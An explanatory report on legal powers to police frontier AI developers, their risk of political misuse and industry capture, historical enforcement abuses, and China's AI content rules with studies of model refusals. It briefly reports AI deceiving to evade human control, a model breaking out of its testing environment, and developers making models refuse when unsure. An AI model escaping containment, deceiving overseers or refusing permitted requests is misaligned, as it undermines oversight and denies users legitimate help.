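# Political misuse and industry capture of the powers used to police AI developers

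## Which powers do governments hold over AI developers?

Governments in the United States and Europe are acquiring legal powers to demand documents from companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), hold back their products, shut them out of markets and fine them. People in office can also use these powers against political opponents, and the largest companies can influence how they are used in order to harm rivals. How serious either danger is depends a lot on the power, since an order to switch off a company's main product is far more severe than a request for documents.

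A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These models learn from large amounts of text, code and images, and each can do many unrelated jobs, from drafting contracts to finding flaws in software. Training one takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and lawmakers have used that cost to define which developers a law covers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties would fall on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years.

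Governments want powers over AI developers because they fear severe misuse, accidents and loss of control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and a model that evades human control by deception. It also explains that punishing a company after the damage works badly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model already on the market, and copies spread once someone steals or publishes a model. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models existing in 2023 were dangerous on that scale. In 2026, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before.

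### From document requests to shutdown orders

Congress has not created a general AI regulator. Roll Call reported that, as of July 2026, lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework, which left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) singled out the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, along with the export rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign transactions after declaring an emergency.

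President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act in this way. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), his executive order required companies to disclose how they trained and secured their largest models and what their safety tests found. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 called only for a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models.

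States have started to fill the gap. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department is known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, and the National Law Review told developers to expect detailed document requests and settlements that require them to change how they operate.

Many of the stronger powers have only been proposed. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes a Senate bill that would require developers to give the Energy Department data, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and design details before deployment. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, views the bill favourably. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a Senate bill that would have banned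 the deployment of risky models outright but did not pass. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In Britain, TechRound reported, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers to turn off AI systems or whole data centres, with the backing of 11 MPs. Campaigners for a worldwide halt on AI would add inspection under a treaty. The most sweeping American draft is *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

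| Power | Who holds or proposed it | How fast it acts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | European Commission; New York's AI office from 2027; US government under the Defense Production Act, as in 2023 | By a deadline that the agency sets | Courts, usually after a company refuses |
| Pre-release review: government testing of an AI model before the public can use it | US agencies, on a voluntary basis; the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would compel disclosure | Before launch, so a slow review means a late product | No settled route while the scheme is voluntary |
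| Licensing: a rule that forbids an activity until an authority has given permission | Neither the US government nor the EU for frontier models; the Center for AI Policy proposed it | 60 days per application in that proposal | An appeal board inside the agency, then courts |
| Stop or recall order | European Commission; proposed for the US Commerce Department (FRONTIER Act) and Homeland Security (AI Kill Switch Act) | In Europe, sometimes after a dialogue with the company; under the US bills, at once in an emergency | EU Court of Justice; federal courts in Washington |
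| Exclusion from government contracts | US agencies, including by supply-chain risk designation | Without prior notice in urgent national security cases | Federal courts, afterwards |
| Export control: a legal restriction on giving foreign countries or foreign nationals access to a product or technology | US Commerce Department | As soon as the department issues a rule or letter | Courts hear constitutional claims, but a 2018 statute rules out most ordinary review |
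| Fine | European Commission; both US bills would add daily fines | Slowly, after a hearing | Courts |
| Emergency powers | US president under general statutes; proposed specifically for AI in the US and Britain | On declaration | Congress, and courts to a limited degree |

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier from its systems and its contractors' work. The Pentagon applied one to Anthropic in 2026.

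The EU has the most complete set of powers written specifically for AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Before it fines a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

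### What makes a power special

Those fines are large, but they belong to ordinary regulation because the company learns the accusation and answers it before it pays. A special enforcement power lets officials stop, exclude, seize or penalise quickly, on broad grounds and with little prior review. It often involves secrecy. Such a measure hurts the company before any hearing, so an official who acts for a bad reason may get what he wanted even if a court later rules against him.

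Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage, which is fairly specific. But it also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing. Behaving contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context" counts. Current models misread instructions often enough that an official could find such a case at most large developers. The Secretary would also update the definitions of which companies and systems the law covers, by rule, every year.

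The order would then bind the company immediately. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but its model might stay shut down throughout. Defying the order while contesting it would be risky, because the fine could reach $20 million a day. The bill covers companies with annual revenue from the technology as low as $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. The Secretary would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the fine, but not before ordering the shutdown. The bill requires the action to be proportionate and the Secretary to report the reasons to Congress. It also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information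 requests, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the order was justified.

Obernolte's bill has tighter limits on the same kind of power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democratic supporter of the bill, sets out the procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The largest developers would each have to retain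 an independent verification organisation, a private body approved by government to check AI developers against safety standards. That organisation would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and some orders would start with such a referral.

Even with these constraints, a provisional and a final order back to back could last 135 days. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a wrongful order might outlast much of a model's commercial life. The bill would also make this procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would presumably not apply to an agency that gave a different reason, such as espionage.

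Apart from any AI bill, the president has general emergency powers. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* counts over 130 special authorities that a declaration of national emergency unlocks, including one to shut down communications facilities. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision the president has been able to veto that vote. Courts are a weaker check here than elsewhere because judicial deference, their practice of accepting an agency's judgement, is strongest in national security cases.

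The Center for AI Policy's April 2024 draft bill, which never became law, went further than either House bill. The newsletter writer Zvi reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would have created a new agency and required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment. In an emergency, which the president could declare for up to a year without Congress, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. The agency's administrator could also take any other action consistent with the statute that they deemed necessary against an imminent major security risk. Anyone who defied an emergency order could have faced 10 to 25 years in prison.

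People disagreed about how much the administrator could do alone. In the libertarian magazine Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson wrote that the administrator could close the frontier industry for six months. The Center's director called the piece "deeply misleading" and replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval (Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). Even by the director's account, one appointed official could have stopped frontier development for two months without the president's approval. Zvi, who supported much of the draft, disliked states of emergency and knew that governments invent them. He still defended the clause because a president must be able to halt a truly dangerous project, and it is better to do so under a statute than to improvise. That is the best argument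 for having special powers, but it does not show how narrow they can be.

### Political misuse and regulatory capture

Political misuse is the use of an enforcement power to punish or silence critics or opponents of those in office. One form is retaliation, an official penalty imposed because of protected speech or political activity. Another is selective enforcement, applying a rule to one party while sparing others who did the same thing. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry shapes regulation to serve private interests over the public's. The company that gains is often an incumbent, a company already established in the market.

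In political misuse, an official drives the decision, and the target usually knows it has been targeted, so it can sue. Industry capture is harder to see because its victims may be a start-up that never launched or a public that got weaker safety rules than it needed, and neither is likely to bring evidence to court.

Political misuse and industry capture can also work together. Suppose an incumbent tells Homeland Security that a competitor's model disobeyed its operators at a power station, and the competitor has been criticising the administration. The incumbent wants the competitor's customers, and an official there wants the criticism to stop. Neither has to admit these motives, because the report may be true. If other developers have had similar incidents and only this one receives a shutdown order, that is selective enforcement. But a judge would see a real incident and a technical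 judgement about danger, and would be inclined to defer to the government.

The 2024 draft would have had the agency score permit applicants partly on their reputation and on their willingness to carry out their safety plans, which could have allowed both political misuse and industry capture. Zvi thought the agency might use these criteria to deny Elon Musk a permit, or to shut out newcomers in general. To guard against capture, the draft barred senior officials from owning AI stocks and excluded anyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years from those posts, but these rules would do little to stop a president who wanted a particular company refused.

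Supporters of frontier AI regulation have acknowledged these dangers from early on. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties and enforcement by a supervisory authority, with licensing for only the riskiest work. Their list of possible harms includes the centralisation of power in the licensed companies, the abuse of government powers by "narrow political interests" or by corrupt or authoritarian regimes, and regulatory capture. They attributed the risk of capture to regulators' need for people who understand the newest models, most of whom work for the companies that make them. The paper's own authors illustrate this, since they include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

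To guard against capture, they suggested using independent experts, involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, rotating regulators between posts, and requiring a waiting period before regulators can join a company they have overseen. They offered less on the abuse of government power, which they called a complex issue. They left others to work out where the authority should sit, what checks it needs, and how little power it could have and still be effective.

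## How has enforcement been turned against political opponents in other industries?

Officials have used antitrust, tax and financial rules against critics, or given people good reason to suspect they had, since long before anyone regulated AI. They seldom had to invent an offence, because usually many companies or groups were breaking a rule, or might have been, and officials could choose which to pursue.

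### How the mechanism works

Suppose 40 companies break a reporting rule and the agency has enough staff for three cases a year. If it chose at random, each company would have a 7.5% chance of facing a case that year. An official who wants to hurt a critic among the 40 only has to make sure that company is one of the three. The critic broke the rule, so the official has a lawful pretext, and the agency can truthfully tell a judge that it cannot pursue everyone. A vague rule gives an official the same freedom, because he can decide case by case what counts as breaking it.

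The critic then starts to lose money well before any ruling, because it has to pay lawyers, customers leave, and investors wait to see what happens. Other companies notice who got into trouble and what it had been saying, and some decide to keep quiet.

A simple model shows when a company will stop criticising. Let Δp be the rise in the chance of enforcement that criticism causes, and L the loss if enforcement comes. Criticism then has an expected cost of Δp × L, and a company that puts a value V on speaking will keep speaking only while

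V > Δp × L

The ordinary risk of enforcement drops out, because the company runs that risk whether it speaks or not.

A hypothetical company would lose $2 billion if an agency kept its main product off the market for several months. Its executives believe that criticising the government raises the chance of this from 2% to 7%, so the expected cost of speaking is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. Few public statements are worth that much to a company, so it will probably stay quiet, even though it would have a 93% chance of escaping enforcement if it spoke. It also has little reason to speak for the industry's sake, because it would bear all the risk, while every company would benefit if its criticism stopped a bad rule.

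Courts can lower L, the company's expected loss from a case, but only if they act before the damage is done. If the penalty is a $2 billion fine that the company pays only if it loses in court, and it expects to win four times out of five, L falls to $400 million plus legal fees, and the cost of criticism falls to about $20 million. If an official can use a special enforcement power to shut off the product before a court rules, L stays close to $2 billion.

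An official may never need to carry out the threat, because executives respond to the Δp they believe in. Carrying it out can even weaken it. Once the agency has imposed the whole penalty, the company has lost L whatever it does, so Δp is zero and it may as well speak. But executives will stop believing a threat that nobody ever carries out, so an official may punish one company to deter the rest. If a single case leads 20 other companies to raise their estimate of Δp from 1% to 5%, the expected cost of criticism rises from $20 million to $100 million for each of them.

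A company that L would bankrupt will be more cautious than the model's expected cost implies, while a founder who cares strongly about an issue may speak out even when the company expects to lose by it. The model also cannot establish a regulator's motive. If the loudest critics happen to be the companies that break the most rules, they will face more enforcement even under an honest regulator. That is why American courts have a separate test for retaliation, and why records of officials' private statements matter so much.

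### Nixon and the television networks

The best private record comes from Richard Nixon's White House, because he taped his conversations. In one 30-day period in 1969, his first year in office, he sent his aides 21 memos about unfavourable press coverage, according to Time. One aide, Jeb Magruder, complained that the daily effort to go after the media was "very unfruitful and wasteful of our time", and proposed an alternative.

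By 1971 the Attorney General, John Mitchell, wanted to bring an antitrust suit against the three national networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, but President Nixon had him wait. Columbia Journalism Review quotes an Oval Office recording in which Nixon said he was "trying to get something out of the networks". If the threat of a suit would do more for him than the suit itself, he said, "then keep the threat". His aide Charles Colson agreed that a pending case gave them "one hell of a club on an economic issue". They wanted friendlier coverage, and White House staff regularly measured how much time the networks gave to stories for and against the president.

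Nixon also saw that once he sued the networks, he could no longer use the threat of a suit against them. *The Washington Post* reported on the tape in 1997, and *Trump, Nixon and Antitrust* (2019), a post on a college class blog, reprints part of the story. "Don't screw them now," Nixon told his aide, because otherwise the networks would "figure that we're done". They would have been defending the suit however they covered him, so the model's Δp would have fallen to zero.

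The government sued the television networks in April 1972, and it had a respectable case. The Department of Justice (1972) accused them of using their control of air time to monopolise evening entertainment. The suits did not cover news programmes. Between 1957 and 1967, the share of prime-time entertainment programmes in which the network held an ownership interest had risen from 49% to 73% at CBS, from 43% to 68% at NBC and from 31% to 86% at ABC. The investigation began in the 1950s, long before Nixon took office, and had paused while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, held its own inquiry.

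The networks argued that the government had sued them for improper motives, violating their First Amendment rights. In July 1974 the judge allowed them to pursue that defence and gave the government 60 days to identify the relevant documents and tapes, including those in the White House. Nixon resigned in August. In September the government agreed to give him custody of his papers, then said the agreement prevented it from complying. Kelleher (1974), in *United States v. National Broadcasting Co*, dismissed the suits for a clear violation of his orders but left the government free to refile them. He did not decide whether the motives had been improper. He accepted a sworn statement from a new Attorney General, William Saxbe, who had reviewed the files and considered the suits well founded.

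The government refiled in December 1974, and the new complaints survived another motion to dismiss over the prosecutors' purpose. NBC settled on terms described in *United States v. Nat. Broadcasting Co., Inc* (Kelleher, 1978). It could no longer acquire a share of the later profits from programmes that others produced, and could fill only two and a half prime-time hours a week with its own. The limit on its own programmes would apply only once CBS and ABC were under similar restrictions. In October 1978, the same judge wrote in *United States v. CBS Inc* (Kelleher, 1978) that the remaining cases "sadly, continue to crawl" towards trial. ABC settled before trial, consenting to the judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States of America v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc* (1980), more than eight years after the first suit.

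The tapes show Nixon using the antitrust case as leverage, and the settlements suggest that the case also had substance. It is less clear whether the leverage worked. CBS announced that it would stop airing analysis immediately after presidential broadcasts, then withdrew the rule (*Moments of Truth*, a 1975 survey of broadcast journalism, reprints both statements). But Nixon was also orchestrating challenges to stations' licences, so the CBS announcement cannot be attributed to the antitrust threat in particular.

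Other presidents have come under similar suspicion. Franklin Roosevelt, angry at his coverage in many newspapers, sent the FCC's chairman a one-sentence memo asking when he would hold a hearing on newspapers that owned radio stations. Columbia Journalism Review considers some of the chairman's worries about concentrated ownership well founded, though tainted by Roosevelt's intentions. The FCC backed off after nearly four years.

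In 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop the telephone company AT&T from buying Time Warner, the owner of CNN. *Trump, Nixon and Antitrust* excerpts a magazine account in which an unnamed source said that President Trump had told aides he wanted the deal blocked and had "mentioned it fifty times". Trump said publicly that he would not get involved, and the department repeatedly said that he had not. The department lost at trial in 2018, and the court did not rule on why it had sued.

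### The US tax agency and political groups

No comparable tape exists for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the evidence of intent is less clear. Groups that want exemption from federal tax can apply to the IRS. Charities may not campaign for or against candidates, but social welfare groups may, as long as this is not their "primary activity". The regulations did not define how to measure that. IRS staff in Cincinnati had to apply this vague rule to a growing number of applications from social welfare groups, which rose from 1,735 in the 2010 fiscal year to 3,357 in 2012.

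In 2010 IRS staff began picking out applications for tax-exempt status from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, labels associated with the conservative movement against the Obama administration. By June 2011 the written criteria also covered groups concerned with government spending, debt or taxes, and case files that "criticize how the country is being run". The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2013), which audits the IRS independently, concluded that these criteria were inappropriate because they were based on names and policy positions rather than on what the tax law allows.

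The IRS hurt these groups mostly by making them wait. The specialists who received the applications stopped working on them for 13 months while waiting for guidance from Washington. By December 2012, the average case had been open for 574 days, compared with 238 days for other applications that needed extra information. Of the 296 cases the auditors reviewed, the IRS had approved 108 and denied none, 28 had been withdrawn, and 160 were still open, some of them through two election cycles. The specialists had also asked 98 groups for information they did not need, in some cases including lists of past and future donors.

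A group cannot appeal until it receives a decision. Charities could sue after waiting 270 days for one, and 32 could do so by May 2012, but none had sued by the time the auditors finished their fieldwork.

TIGTA also tested whether the screening caught the right applications. It found no sign of significant campaigning in 91 of the 296 cases. It then sampled the social welfare applications that staff had not sent to the specialists and estimated that about 185 of them showed such signs. Every sampled application with one of the three conservative names had gone to the specialists. This comes close to selective enforcement, although TIGTA did not assess the politics of any group, including those that staff had overlooked.

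IRS officials told the auditors that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria, and staff said they had used "Tea Party" as shorthand for any political case. TIGTA blamed poor management. Only first-line managers had approved the wording. When the director of the exempt organisations office learned of the expanded criteria in June 2011, she immediately ordered a change. Six months later, the specialists went back to criteria based on policy positions without telling senior management. The Justice Department ended a criminal investigation in 2015 without charging anyone.

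Four years after its first report, TIGTA published a second, *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017), which found that the IRS had potentially used 259 screening criteria between 2004 and 2013. Most concerned matters such as fraud or links to terrorism. The auditors examined 17, chosen mainly from suggestions by congressional staff of both parties. Some of these covered left-leaning groups, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and successors to ACORN, a community organising network that many Republicans wanted investigated. The auditors found 146 political cases that the IRS had handled while the criteria were in use, and could confirm that it had used the criteria in 83 of them.

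Some left-leaning groups had received much the same treatment. All five "Occupy" cases and eight of the 14 ACORN cases took more than a year, and six of the 14 ACORN groups received unnecessary questions. The ACORN criterion has the clearest political origin of any in the two reports, because the IRS adopted it after members of Congress sent in allegations about the organisation.

But the treatment does not look equal. The largest category in the second report was "Progressive", with 61 cases, and the IRS finished 53 of them within a year. The second report also quotes an internal IRS count from July 2012, which covered the cases in the first report. Roughly three-quarters of the 199 social welfare applications seemed to come from conservative groups and fewer than ten from liberal ones, judging by name alone. A bipartisan Senate investigation reached a similar conclusion in 2015.

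Even those proportions do not prove bias, because conservatives were founding many new groups in those years and nobody knows what share of all political applicants were conservative. Nobody can reconstruct how the other criteria worked, either. The IRS had kept a list of affected applications for only one of the 17, so the auditors had to search for likely names. Only three of the 21 former employees they approached agreed to an interview. TIGTA declined to judge whether any of the 17 criteria had been appropriate.

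Together, the two audits show that the IRS singled out groups on both sides by name. More of those groups were conservative, and the conservative ones generally waited longer. Neither audit found that anyone in the White House had ordered it. Careless officials with a vague rule can do as much harm as hostile ones, so the reason may not have mattered much to an applicant who missed two elections.

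### Ant Group and Alibaba

The Chinese government moved much faster against Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba and controlling shareholder of its financial affiliate, Ant Group. On 24 October 2020 he told a Shanghai conference attended by senior financial officials that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that outdated regulation was holding back innovation. Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history.

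On 2 November, four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives, and the authorities published draft rules for online lenders. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. In its public notice, it cited the meeting with regulators and changes in the regulatory environment, and said that Ant might no longer meet listing or disclosure requirements. The Hong Kong half of the sale stopped too. Alibaba, which owned about a third of Ant, lost around 8% of its market value in a day.

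The regulators had a serious argument. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan in consumer loans but kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books, so banks would carry most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. The draft rules would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Officials probably did not write these rules in the nine days after the speech, but they could have published them months earlier, before Ant had taken orders from investors. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month, citing Chinese officials, that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt Ant's share sale after the speech angered him. The exchange's notice did not mention the speech.

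In December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, opened an investigation into Alibaba. In April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, and the law allowed up to 10%. The authority itself said Alibaba had been doing this since 2015, and competitors had complained about it for years. The government had thus tolerated a known violation until Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, fell out of favour. But in October 2021 the same authority fined Meituan, a food delivery company, 3% of its domestic sales for a similar practice, and Meituan's founder had not given a speech like Ma's. The authority may have been going to pursue Alibaba anyway, and Ma's speech may only have made it the first target.

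Ma stayed out of public view for about three months, and Alibaba accepted the fine without contesting it. The founders of two other large Chinese internet companies, Pinduoduo and ByteDance, gave up their leading posts in the first half of 2021. They cited personal and business reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much Ma's experience influenced them. The fine was a small part of the cost to Ma's companies, because Ant also lost its share sale before any authority had found that it had broken a rule.

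### What statistics on political connections can show

Well-documented cases are rare and probably unrepresentative, so economists have looked for political influence in large sets of enforcement records. They have mostly studied favours rather than punishments. Favours also appear in Nixon's tapes. In 1971 Richard McLaren, the antitrust chief who had recommended the suits against the networks, wanted to take a case involving the conglomerate ITT to the Supreme Court. In a phone call transcribed by the Nixon Library, Nixon ordered the department's second-in-command, Richard Kleindienst, to "stay the hell out of it" and said that McLaren would be gone within an hour if anyone misunderstood.

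The department settled the case that year. Time's *Reopening ITT* reported the charge that the department had given ITT relatively favourable terms shortly after the company pledged up to $400,000 for the Republican convention. The officials involved flatly disputed the charge, and Nixon said in the call that he had nothing to do with the company. Kleindienst later pleaded guilty to a minor offence over his Senate testimony about the case.

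The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices company accounts in the United States. *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (Maria Correia, 2014) found that companies with political connections, measured by their political contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face an SEC enforcement action and paid lower penalties when they did. The association was stronger for contributions to politicians with more power over the SEC, and for lobbyists who had once worked there. This is what we would expect if connections led to leniency. But companies choose whether to donate and lobby, and those that do may also differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as the quality of their lawyers.

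In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Amanda Heitz, Youan Wang and Zigan Wang (2023) used close elections to the U.S. Congress to separate the effect of political connections from other differences between companies. When a candidate wins by a very small margin, luck largely decides which donors gain a connection in office, so companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise be much like those that backed narrow losers. After the election, the companies that had backed winners did not change how much they polluted, yet they faced less enforcement and lower penalties, so it is hard to argue that they were treated better because they were cleaner. The method only measures connections made through donations in tight races, which may matter more or less than a long friendship with a safe incumbent.

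Companies can be connected to politicians through location as well as donations. *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), by Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao, found that merging companies got more favourable reviews if they were based in the home districts or states of powerful politicians on the committees that oversee the antitrust agencies. The study also used events that changed these links for reasons unrelated to the mergers, which strengthens the case that the politicians influenced the reviews. It does not establish that anyone asked for a favour. Agency staff may have eased off unprompted because they knew who oversees them, or a politician may have passed on a real concern about local jobs.

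The three studies have consistent results, and two of them have designs that go beyond correlation. They are good evidence that well-connected American companies get gentler treatment, even from agencies that are supposed to be independent of politics. That is closer to industry capture than to the punishment of critics. Suppose an agency acts against 4% of connected companies and 6% of the rest. The unconnected companies are treated more harshly because they lack connections, but most of them have never criticised anyone, so the gap doesn't measure how the agency treats opponents. To measure that, a researcher would need to record what companies said about the government and compare critics with silent companies that had committed similar violations.

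Even that comparison would miss the threats that worked best. If Δp × L is high enough, nearly every company stays quiet and the agency has no critics left to punish. Its enforcement record would then look like that of an agency that had never threatened anyone.

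## Can rules on AI be used to control political speech?

Officials can change what a television network broadcasts by threatening it. Because millions of people use the same few AI models, officials who decide which models companies may offer can influence what all those people read when they ask about a party, a leader or a protest, and most of them will never hear of the rule that shaped the answer.

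A government can influence political speech through AI developers by making certain refusals a condition of offering a model. The developer then removes material from the training data, trains the model to decline some requests, or adds filters that block certain words, and these changes affect every user. Outsiders have trouble seeing any of this. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can find and count the posts a social network deletes, but only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. The restrictions also reach private work that social networks never policed, such as drafting a petition.

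Developers have a reason to restrict more than the government demands. A company earns almost nothing by answering one more question about a banned protest, and it could lose its permission to operate if the answer is forbidden. When the company can't tell whether an answer is allowed, its safest choice is to have the model decline.

### China's registration and content tests

China has the most complete working system for controlling political speech through AI rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm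 with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening the service to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes this as government approval before release, so the filing works as a licence in practice. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the filing, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

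The Chinese technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required providers to assess their own services and submit the report when they filed. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks, eight of which count as violations of socialist core values. These eight include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and "false and harmful information", alongside terrorism and pornography. Most of the other 23 cover matters that democracies also regulate, such as discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Providers therefore test for political dissent and leaked personal data in the same assessment.

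The provider first samples each source of training data, both before and after collecting from it, and must drop the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also builds a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks listed under socialist values, and updates it every week. Then it writes banks of questions and tests the model on them.

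| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers in general | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

With the smallest samples, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China, and has to train it on which ones to answer.

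The same standard requires providers to monitor what users type and to announce that they will suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy content.

Providers write their own test questions, so they decide much of the detail. Ant Group, Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. But specialised teams from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have audited how models handle politically sensitive queries, according to a Carnegie Endowment account cited by Pan and Xu. After a campaign between April and July 2025, the CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable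 data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

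Censored training text, rather than any rule on AI, might explain why Chinese models refuse more often than foreign ones. If it did, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that predated the 2023 measures, also refused least. These results are consistent with an effect of regulation, but a single early model is weak evidence of a change over time, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

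In a tighter experiment in 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, in sets of three that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. The four Chinese models in their main comparison refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. One of them, Kimi, offered a framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

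The four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, although no Chinese regulator licenses them. Their developers may have trained them to be cautious when users could face arrest, or the models may have picked up this caution from their training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The research also did not establish that Chinese models as a group are unusually strict about politics. In a separate test on harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others, but that difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. The contrast within each Chinese model, where only the place names changed, is much stronger evidence.

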